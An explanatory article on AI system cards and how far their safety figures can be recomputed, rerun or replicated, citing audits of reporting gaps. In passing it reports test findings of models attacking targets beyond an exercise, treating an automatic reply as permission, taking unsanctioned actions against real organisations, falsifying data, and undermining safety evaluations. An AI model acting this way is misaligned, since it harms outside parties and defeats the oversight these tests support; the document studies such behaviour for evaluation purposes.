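# System cards whose safety figures can be recomputed from the evidence

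## System cards and what it means to check a figure

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about a system it is releasing. It describes test results, safeguards and known risks. Much of it consists of figures, such as the share of harmful requests the model refused, how often attacks succeeded and how many answers contained a factual error. The developer usually runs the tests, chooses the scoring rules, counts the results and writes them up. To recompute a figure, an outsider needs things the card seldom includes, such as the test records, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model.

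### From model cards to system cards

The system card grew out of a shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a one- or two-page record to each trained model they release. Above all, it called for developers to break results down by group, because an average can hide a failure. For instance, commercial face-recognition systems had made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and people discovered this only once the systems were in use. The template's nine headings cover matters such as the model's version, intended uses, metrics and evaluation data. The template doesn't require item-by-item results, so a reader who doubts a score has to run the test again, even if the model card is complete.

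Models usually reach the public as part of a larger system, though. The same image classifier may flag harmful posts in one product and help choose recommendations in another, so a card about the classifier leaves out most of what users encounter. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) made this argument and introduced a card for the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta later released 22 such cards for Facebook and Instagram to explain ranking to users.

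OpenAI used the label differently. It wrote a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2, which its *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to, and in March 2023 OpenAI (2023) included a much longer one in its technical report on the language model GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card* was a release document about danger, and the "system" it covered included use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model. More than 50 outside experts probed the system, and the company compared an early version with the one it launched. Much of the evidence consisted of sample exchanges, which OpenAI called cherry-picked. The company also built internal tests for content such as hate speech and self-harm advice, and scored the outputs with classifiers and human analysis.

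The terms "model card" and "system card" have never had settled meanings. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) calls itself a "model card" in its second paragraph. Section names vary too: *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) counted 947 different ones across the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from the model-hosting site Hugging Face. It is therefore safer to classify a claim by its subject than by the title above it. The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) offers a workable division. A model card covers a model that people may reuse in many products. A system card covers the assembled product, with its filters, tools, instructions and human review. An evaluation report covers a single inquiry: the question, the exact object under test, the procedure, the results and the uncertainty.

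Unlike all of these, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has to show, for example, why a refusal rate established in an evaluation report is good enough.

Readers checking a safety figure need to know which model it was measured on. GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose among them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) concentrates on the fast model and the reasoning model. OpenAI did not rerun the safety evaluations for a more powerful setting of the reasoning model, because it judged the existing results to be "strong proxies". That judgment may well have been right, but a user who looks up the safety score for the more powerful setting will find one measured on a slightly different system.

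### What a current card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a long web page with a change log at the top. It covers training data, the rules for using the model inside the company, responses to harmful requests, resistance to attacks, health advice, factual errors, and alignment, meaning whether the model stays within what its users and developers want. For harmful requests, the main metric is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break OpenAI's policies.

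OpenAI qualifies that metric in three ways. The company picked the prompts because earlier models handled them badly, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. It ran the tests without the filters that protect the product. It also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets have changed.

Anthropic's cards are similar. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins with evaluations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for severe risks. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 also lists tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty and behaviour when the model acts on its own, along with a long alignment assessment. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to a separate risk report, which Anthropic has redacted.

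Google DeepMind instead splits the material between model cards and separate safety reports. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is meant to provide "essential information", including limitations, mitigations and safety performance. The reports contain the full results, which the cards summarise. In the report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind examines how the model might help someone cause mass harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear means, and calls its estimates of that harm highly uncertain.

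A card can also arrive late. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that Google had not yet published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a week after a spokesperson had called it "forthcoming". The company had promised transparency at a summit in Seoul the year before.

OpenAI also publishes safety results outside its system cards, on a Safety Evaluations Hub it opened in May 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the hub had four groups of results: harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), factual errors, and instruction hierarchy (whose orders a model follows when they conflict). OpenAI explained that system cards gave the metrics at launch and the hub would continue reporting them afterward. It also told readers to expect the tests to change. eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is "Making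 AI Models More Secure"* (2025) quotes its explanation that older tests stop showing meaningful differences between models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page collects its system cards and their addenda.

Updating a page is good practice, but it makes the scores harder to check. A score on a page that changes can be checked only if it comes with a date, a model version and a test version. For example, OpenAI's comparison scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch.

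### An invented figure

Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its model was "safe on 98.8% of 1,000 harmful requests". This example is invented and simpler than most real figures, but developers produce real ones in much the same way.

A harness sends the 1,000 requests to the model. The harness is the software that presents test items, gives the model tools and records what it does. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether each output counts as safe, and marks 988 safe and 12 unsafe. The evaluation log is the stored record of the prompts, outputs, tool calls, settings and verdicts. Someone then divides 988 by 1,000 and enters the result in the card. The developer may also publish a hash of the log, which is a short value computed from the file that changes if the file changes. A checker who later receives the log can use the hash to tell whether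 the file has been altered.

The reader sees only one number from all this, and sometimes less detail than the invented sentence gives. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports a score of 0.995 for the reasoning model on jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime. The table gives the category, the name of the metric and the scores, but not the number of prompts, so 0.995 could mean one failure in 200 or 50 in 10,000.

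### Four levels of checking

The easiest check is to recompute the figure from the stored item-by-item results. The checker needs the thousand verdicts and the rule for counting them, but not access to the model. Recomputing catches mistakes made between the verdicts and the published figure, such as a division error, a number copied from another model's column, or items left out of the total. Suppose 200 of the requests ended in a software error and the developer counted them as safe. The model answered only 800 requests, 788 of them safely, so the figure should be 98.5% rather than 98.8%. A checker would notice this if the records mark the errors, but someone reading only the card could not.

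A checker who recomputes a figure takes every verdict as given. Rescoring means running the original grader again, or a different one, on the stored outputs. This requires the requests, the full outputs and the grader's instructions, plus the grader itself if the aim is to repeat the original scoring. Rescoring reveals verdicts that are wrong, inconsistent or dependent on a lenient reading of the rules. If a stricter grader marks 30 outputs unsafe, the figure drops to 97.0%, and someone has to read the disputed outputs to find out which grader was right.

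Disagreement on this scale would not be surprising. When OpenAI compared the model that graded GPT-5's factual accuracy with human judges, the two agreed on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that its grader tended to catch more errors than the humans did. That may be true, but readers would need the claims and the verdicts, not just the percentage, to judge it.

A rerun repeats the same test on the same model version with the same settings. It requires the requests, the harness, the settings and access to that version, which the developer may have since replaced. Rerunning can reveal that a log does not come from the stated model, or that an error in the original run carried over into the log. OpenAI's change log for Astra includes an example of such an error. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench,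 a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. Recomputing the first scores from the records of the faulty runs would have reproduced the same wrong scores.

Deliberately changing one setting can be just as informative. Anthropic reran 11 problems for Claude Opus 4.6 after blocking sources that leaked the answers, and 8 of the model's answers were still correct.

A model's output usually varies from one run to the next, so small differences between runs prove little. If a rerun of the invented test gave 9 or 15 unsafe outputs, that would not show that the developer had made a mistake, but a result of 60 would need an explanation.

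Replication means testing the same claim independently, with new test items or a new method. The checker needs access to the model and the skill to build a good test, but not the developer's records. Replication can reveal that a figure holds only for the developer's own items, perhaps because the model trained on similar ones or because the requests were unusually blunt. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's tests had found OpenAI's reasoning models robust across a range of scenarios, and that this reinforced its own similar results.

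Two sound tests of the same property can also give very different numbers. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted indirect prompt injection 99.79% of the time in internal tests. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used its own collection of 1,810 attacks and estimated that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts per scenario 8.5% of the time. Part of the gap arises because Gray Swan's figure allows repeated attempts. If the internal failure rate of 0.21% applied to 15 independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the attacks and test set-ups, and both numbers may have been calculated correctly.

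Replication cannot replace simpler checks against the original records. If an outsider's new test gives 93% where the developer published 98.8%, the difference might come from the new items, the grader, the settings or an arithmetic error. Someone with the original records can check the arithmetic in an afternoon.

### Taking a figure on someone's word

A reader who finds 98.8% in a system card takes the developer's word for it. A verifiable safety report would link the figure to records from which a permitted checker could derive it again. Access needs permission because the records may be dangerous. The 12 unsafe outputs, for example, might contain working instructions for causing serious harm. Current cards seldom offer this kind of check. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues that where the path from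 measurement to safety claim breaks, even a candid and detailed card gives the public only a summary of the company's judgement.

A figure that can be recomputed may still be false. If a grader passed any output that began with an apology, including those that went on to give the instructions, a reader could recompute the 98.8% exactly and it would still be wrong.

It is a much weaker word than "safe". Even if every verdict is correct, the thousand requests might all be in English, or come from people who gave up after one refusal. OpenAI gives a similar caution about one of Astra's best results. The company planted a forbidden shortcut in a set of very hard hacking problems, and Astra never attacked it. But the test involved only two planted services, and OpenAI warns that a rate of zero there does not show that the model would respect every limit on its authority in the real world.

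## How many published safety claims can be checked today

Several research teams have measured how often outsiders could check what AI developers publish, and found low rates. In one audit, 21% of claims passed. In another, 26.3% of safety claims had good support. In a database of about 100,000 test results, only 3.5% of entries included even the basic settings needed to rerun the test.

These teams mostly asked whether a document describes its test well enough for a reader to assess or repeat it. None of them counted how many figures come with the records needed to recompute them. Developers publish descriptions more often than records, so the share of figures an outsider could recompute is probably even smaller.

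### Claims judged one at a time

Two audits of individual claims appeared at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether a reader could validate a developer's claims using only the information released with them. The audit covered 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Chaudhury scored each claim on a six-field reproducibility rubric and found that 21% (about 13) were directly verifiable.

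The remaining claims failed mainly because their wording was ambiguous, the test procedure was not fully described, or checkers lacked access to the material they needed. The first two problems are much easier to fix than the third. The claim that a model is "safer than its predecessor" can't be tested until someone defines "safer", which a clearer sentence would do. Completing a description of the procedure, such as by adding the number of prompts behind a refusal rate, takes perhaps a paragraph. Providing access is harder because the developer may have to share the test itself.

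Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and 61 claims is a small sample. Even if the claims had been drawn at random from everything developers publish, sampling error alone would leave the true share anywhere between roughly 13% and 33%. The 21% covers performance claims as well as safety claims, so it is not a rate for safety figures alone.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* reports results for safety claims separately. It audits 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. Mahule rated the claims on a three-point scale aligned with the work of the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Of all the claims, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.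 The remaining safety claims, nearly half, had some support but not enough.

Mahule resampled the claims and estimated that between 33.5% and 42.8% of claims overall were well supported. This range accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for the possibility that a second rater would apply a different standard for "well supported". The range would be wider for the safety claims alone because there are fewer of them.

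Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so the cards there are a poor guide to the long documents that OpenAI or Anthropic publish, but they do show how developers tend to report safety evaluation. In its own set of 100 Hugging Face cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Many mentioned safety evaluation, but few described it in any depth. One likely reason is that a well-known capability benchmark needs little description, because its name identifies a public dataset and a scoring rule. Developers more often write their own safety tests, so readers know only what the developers choose to report about them.

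### Settings for a rerun

A larger count, in *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), used software rather than human raters. The paper combines public test results from leaderboards, evaluation software and community contributions into one database covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organisations. The body of the paper gives the total as 101,955 results and the abstract gives 101,843, a difference too small to matter. The breakdowns match the total in the body.

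The team sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For each one, they checked whether the record included the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum output length. For agentic tests, in which a model works through many steps with tools, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

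At least one of these was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The length limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agentic tests, the plan and the limits were missing every time. The list leaves out the random seed and the hardware, so some of the remaining 3.5% might still be impossible to rerun faithfully.

Developers documented their results less completely than outsiders did. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database held both a developer's result and someone else's. On average, the developers' entries had 0.0% of the basic fields filled, and the outsiders' entries had 16.6%. Both groups reported on the same models and benchmarks, so the gap can't be due to developers choosing tests that are harder to document.

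The 0.0% figure could come partly from how the database collects its results. Common evaluation software records settings automatically in files the database can read directly, but the database may miss a temperature setting that a developer mentions in the middle of a long PDF. Reuel and colleagues maintain that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is reasonable, but it applies only to those sources, and a careful reader of the original PDFs might arrive at a figure somewhat above 0.0%.

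Even if a card gave complete settings, outsiders could not always reproduce its results. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or proprietary methods. Others need very large computing budgets, or configurations that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public.

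When Simula published its analysis, ordinary users could not rerun anything, because Anthropic had shut down both models for all users to comply with a US export-control directive. The analysis also describes a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. If that safeguard is active during a rerun, the checker may be measuring a weaker system than the one in the card, with no way to tell.

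Simula found similar limits in the OpenAI and Google cards. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than those two companies about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, the leaking of test material into a model's training data. But it found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some contamination details that its earlier cards included.

### When someone else has measured the same thing

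A reader who can't rerun a test can still compare the developer's score with an outsider's, but both are seldom available. In the database that Reuel and colleagues built, 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party.

Of the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported on the same metric, 94 (51.9%) had scores that differed by more than 5%. The paper also found a gap of that size in only 7.2% of all the pairs that more than one party had reported. The two percentages have different denominators, presumably because many pairs have no metric in common to compare. The 51.9% applies to the 181 groups, not to the whole database.

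A gap of more than 5% can arise by chance, without anyone having made a mistake. The team applied the same threshold to every benchmark and did not adjust it for random variation. On a test with 40 questions, three changed answers are enough to exceed it.

In the same data, results that came only from the developer made up just 0.8% of the safety category, compared with 15.1% of the agentic category and 12.5% of the general one. Most scores on public safety benchmarks come from outsiders rather than the company selling the model.

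This finding is of limited use for judging system cards. An outsider's score is independent, but it is still unconfirmed if nobody else has run the test. The database also consists of results on named benchmarks with a public record, while much of the safety evidence in a system card, such as Astra's safe completion rate, comes from the developer's own private tests. Outsiders cannot report a competing score on private prompts without access to them, so the 0.8% is very weak evidence about such figures.

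### What the most detailed reports leave out

The counts so far include both careful and careless documents. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) covers three of the most detailed reports available, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. It examines only their tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology.

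Three researchers checked how each test was reported against STREAM, a checklist of what such a report should contain. The checklist has 28 entries, but at most 23 apply to any single test because some are alternatives, such as the separate sets for human and automatic graders. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the entries separately, and all three then settled disagreements. They sent the results to the companies and considered their objections before finalising the scores.

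A developer that copied the best practice from each of the three reports would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully. All of the actual tests fell well short of that. For o3, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The best result was 11 of 23 for Claude 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

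All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. For example, none of the developers published a sample question from these tests. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps needed to make them. A reader can't tell from that description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project, which imply very different levels of danger. The developers also didn't specify which results would have changed their conclusions about the risk.

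A test's format can change what its scores mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires finding all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The first version may have been too easy to separate them. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, so this was hardly concealment. But a reader who recomputed the 59% would have confirmed a correct number and probably concluded, wrongly, that o3 was no better than o1 at these tasks.

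Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other published work. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the expert score for one test came from a harder version. Someone worried about biological weapons could draw quite different conclusions from the two comparisons.

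The comparison has weaknesses. The three researchers helped write the standard they applied, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some entries differently. The developers published their reports before STREAM existed, so they weren't trying to meet it. Three reports from 2025 also can't represent the cards of late 2026, and the researchers had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed.

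However, the average score on a broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This annual academic project scores developers on how much they disclose about their models and business practices. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Much of the index also concerns training data, computing power and how people use the models, so a company could score well without publishing the evidence needed to check its refusal rate.

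A developer can also disclose a result in full and still leave readers with the wrong impression. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. Simula's complaint is that this result sits beneath a reassuring headline, not that Anthropic hid it. Simula also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A rubric that counts missing fields would not detect this problem, because whether a headline is too reassuring is a matter of judgement.

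### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

It is tempting to average these results into one number for the whole industry. The table shows why that number would mean nothing.

| Source | What it counted | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhury | Claims that a reader can verify from the released information | 61 claims from 12 developers | 21% |
| Mahule | Safety claims with good support | The safety claims among 412 claims from Hugging Face cards and HELM reports | 26.3% |
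| Reuel and colleagues | Combinations of model, benchmark and metric with all the basic rerun settings | 50,461 combinations | 3.5% |
| Reed and colleagues | Reporting criteria that at least one of three reports met at least partly | 23 criteria | 16 of 23 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Points for company disclosure | Major developers in 2025 | Average of 40 out of 100 |

The percentages are shares of different things, including claims, which are sentences that someone picked out of a document, and database combinations, each of which may be a single line scraped from a leaderboard. One document can contain dozens of claims, and the auditor decides where one ends and the next begins. The samples may also overlap, since both Mahule and Reuel's team drew on HELM, so an average of the percentages could count some evidence twice.

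The standards also differ. If a developer publishes every prompt and output behind a refusal rate but omits the temperature, a reader could recompute the rate exactly and an auditor might well call the claim verifiable, but the database would count it as a failure. A vaguely worded claim that names a respected benchmark and gives all the settings could pass in the database but fail an audit.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) had the same problem when it put the safety scores of ten models on a common scale, using seven indicators that included resistance to attacks, privacy and transparency. The paper warns that a common scale does not make the underlying test procedures equivalent. It also plays down its ranking of the models because 13 of the 70 basic entries were estimates. Averaging the audits would have the same defect and be harder to justify, because the audits don't even measure the same kind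 of object.

A simple count also gives every claim the same weight. A developer that documents nine minor results perfectly but leaves out everything about its test for help with biological weapons would score 90%, even though most readers would care more about that test than about the other nine results.

### An uncheckable figure may still be correct

The audit tested whether readers could verify the claims in Chaudhury's sample, not whether the claims were true, so it doesn't show that 79% of them are false. If a developer correctly counts 988 safe answers out of 1,000 but doesn't publish the log, the reported figure of 98.8% is still accurate, even though readers can't check it.

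Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain part of the instructions for making one. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because later models may train on them.

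But confidentiality explains only some of the gaps. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI says that most developers' biological tests are too opaque for an outsider to know what they measure. It accepts that developers may be trying to keep hazardous information from spreading, but doubts that this fully explains the opacity. The omissions the audits found support that doubt. A company has good reason to withhold questions about weapons, but it is hard to see how the number of questions, the temperature or an already published expert score could help an attacker.

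Safety claims based on dangerous material can still be partly checked. Under STREAM, a developer that withholds sensitive details can still get credit if an independent party confirms them. Reed and colleagues also suggest publishing an example question with the most sensitive parts removed, such as the name of the pathogen, as OpenAI had done in earlier work. If a company does neither, its numbers may still be right, but readers have to trust the company.

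These audits can't show how often uncheckable figures are wrong. OpenAI's correction of Astra's HealthBench scores shows that mistakes do reach published cards, but OpenAI announced that one itself. To estimate an error rate, someone would need to pick a sample of uncheckable figures, get access to the records behind them and recalculate them.

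## How the test run shapes the figure

A safety figure measures a model's behavior under particular test conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises, and the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. AISI then ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, and the count fell to 2 of 500. OpenAI gives both counts in Astra's system card, and either one alone would give a badly incomplete picture of the model.

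A rerun therefore needs a record of every condition that could change the result. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what a reader needs to assess a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts: the prompts, the judging procedure, the scoring rules and a version identifier. A checker with only those items would still have to guess the system prompt, the sampling settings and whether any filters were on. The table gives a fuller list.

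| Input | What a rerun needs |
|---|---|
| Model version | An identifier for the exact version, and the test date |
| System prompt | The full text, plus any automatic replies the model receives during the run |
| Safeguards | Which filters were on, and their versions |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, other limits on word choice, reasoning effort and any random seed |
| Limits | The maximum tokens, time and cost per run |
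| Tools | The tools available, the level of internet access and the version of any model that simulates them |
| Harness | The code, and what it lets the model remember between steps |
| Attempts | The number of runs, and the rule for interrupted ones |
| Websites and services | A stored copy, or at least the dates of use |

### Model version and system prompt

One name can cover several versions of a model. Reuel and colleagues note that public sources may list the same model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", and only the second name points to a dated version. OpenAI first documented GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, and its list of system cards includes October updates for both, so a score for "GPT-6 Luna" is hard to interpret without a date.

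Outside testers often work on an unfinished version of a model. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days with what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. An outsider would need to know what changed afterwards to judge whether that description is fair.

Sometimes test results lead a developer to change the model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it changed the conditions under which both GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests, after seeing that their resistance to jailbreaks had slipped. The results that prompted the change describe the earlier models, so only tests that OpenAI repeated afterwards can describe the models it released.

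OpenAI measured the effect of one policy in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The policy tells the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval. In simulated workplaces without the policy, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks 18.8% of the time, and Astra did so 3.4% of the time. With the policy, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's without the policy and less than three times Astra's with it. Users get the policy by default, so the comparison with it is closer to what they would experience.

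Messages sent during the run also affect the figure. In AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated that as approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A reply of "no" would probably have lowered Astra's attack rate and left the other two models' rates unchanged, so anyone rerunning the test needs the exact wording of the reply.

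### Safeguards on or off

A released model usually runs behind separate programs, often called classifiers, that block dangerous requests or outputs. Developers may test with or without them, and one card can contain both kinds of result. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports safe completion rates and jailbreak resistance for the model alone, but it ran the tests for users under 18 with age-specific protections in place. Gray Swan's outside test of hidden instructions also used a version with safeguards enabled. A reader who compares two figures from the card may therefore be comparing the model alone with a protected version.

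Refusals trained into a model lower its score on tests of dangerous knowledge, and testers can't switch them off the way they can switch off a filter. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, against OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. The model's real knowledge presumably lies between the two, and OpenAI treats the higher number as a cautious upper bound. Testing a version without refusal training should narrow the range.

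AISI's September 2026 results for Astra, for example, are easy to apply to the wrong product because AISI tested the model before its public release and with its cyber classifiers switched off. The exercises posed a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in a setting where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the result of every tool call, so Astra could not reach a real system. In these exercises, a supply-chain attack meant getting malicious code into software that other people use. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* points out that AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

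The 29.2% rate is for a pre-release model without its filters, in scenarios that AISI built around a known kind of failure. The same model would complete fewer attacks with working filters, and Help Net Security reports AISI as saying that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. The rate would be about 1.5% if the filters stopped 19 attacks in 20, or 14.6% if they stopped half. Someone would have to run the exercises again with the filters on to find the actual rate.

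The original test is still reasonable, because a working filter hides what the model would otherwise do, and filters can fail. But the result measures the model's tendencies, and most readers want to know how the product behaves.

Even the two published accounts of AISI's work on Astra give different rates. OpenAI's card gives 60 in 499, or 12.0%, while the other account gives 29.2%. AISI may have changed the scenarios, the definition of a successful attack or the model version between the two, but readers can't tell which from the percentages alone.

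Headlines make the problem worse. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every run. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, names the product, but only the article's later paragraphs mention that the tested models lacked the guardrails of the public versions. Five hours was also the fastest of 12 runs, and the median was about 15 hours.

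### Settings, limits and tools

A model that almost always refuses a request may occasionally comply at a high temperature. The top-p setting also affects a model's choice of words, by ruling out the least likely ones. Many current models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before acting.

Reasoning effort can change how often a model misbehaves, so each rate should be reported with its effort setting. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. The system card gives 55.4% at maximum effort for what appears to be the same test. Either a different effort setting or a different selection of tasks would explain the gap.

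Limits on tokens and time matter most in tests of dangerous capabilities. AISI has found that raising the cap on computing changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve and how fast the field seems to advance. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 12 hours, at least half of each model's successes would have become failures, and a reader might have concluded that the network was fairly safe from both models.

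The tools given to a model determine which kinds of harm a test can detect. In a July 2026 exercise, AISI gave models live internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. Without internet access, the same models could not have harmed anyone outside the test, so the count would have been zero even if their behaviour were no better.

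Simulated tools are safer than real ones, but they add another model to the record. To estimate how Astra would behave as a coding agent inside the company, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks and had a language model produce the tool responses. A second model compared the simulated continuations with the originals and picked Astra's simulated one as real 42.6% of the time. A score of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart, so the simulation was fairly convincing but imperfect. With a different simulator, Astra would see different responses and might act differently.

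### The harness

The clearest recent measurement of a harness effect comes from a capability test, not a safety test. ARC Prize, a non-profit, runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that models must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that the same model's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The two harnesses differ mostly in how they handle memory. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, a process called compaction. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the Standard harness. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098.

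OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a similar result for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's original harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

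OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its own products do. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is sound when the claim is about the product. ARC Prize wants to test every model under the same minimal conditions, which is the fairer way to compare developers. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with labels.

Without the labels, people compare scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread widely alongside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had printed the same comparison itself. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol but much smaller than the published comparison implied.

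A harness could distort a safety figure in either direction. A model that loses its earlier plans may look safer because it fails at a long attack it could otherwise have carried out, while one that loses an earlier warning may look worse because it repeats a forbidden action. Without a test in a second harness, it is hard to know which effect is larger.

### Attempts and the outside world

The number of runs limits what a test can detect. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification, and the card might have given a reassuring rate of 0%.

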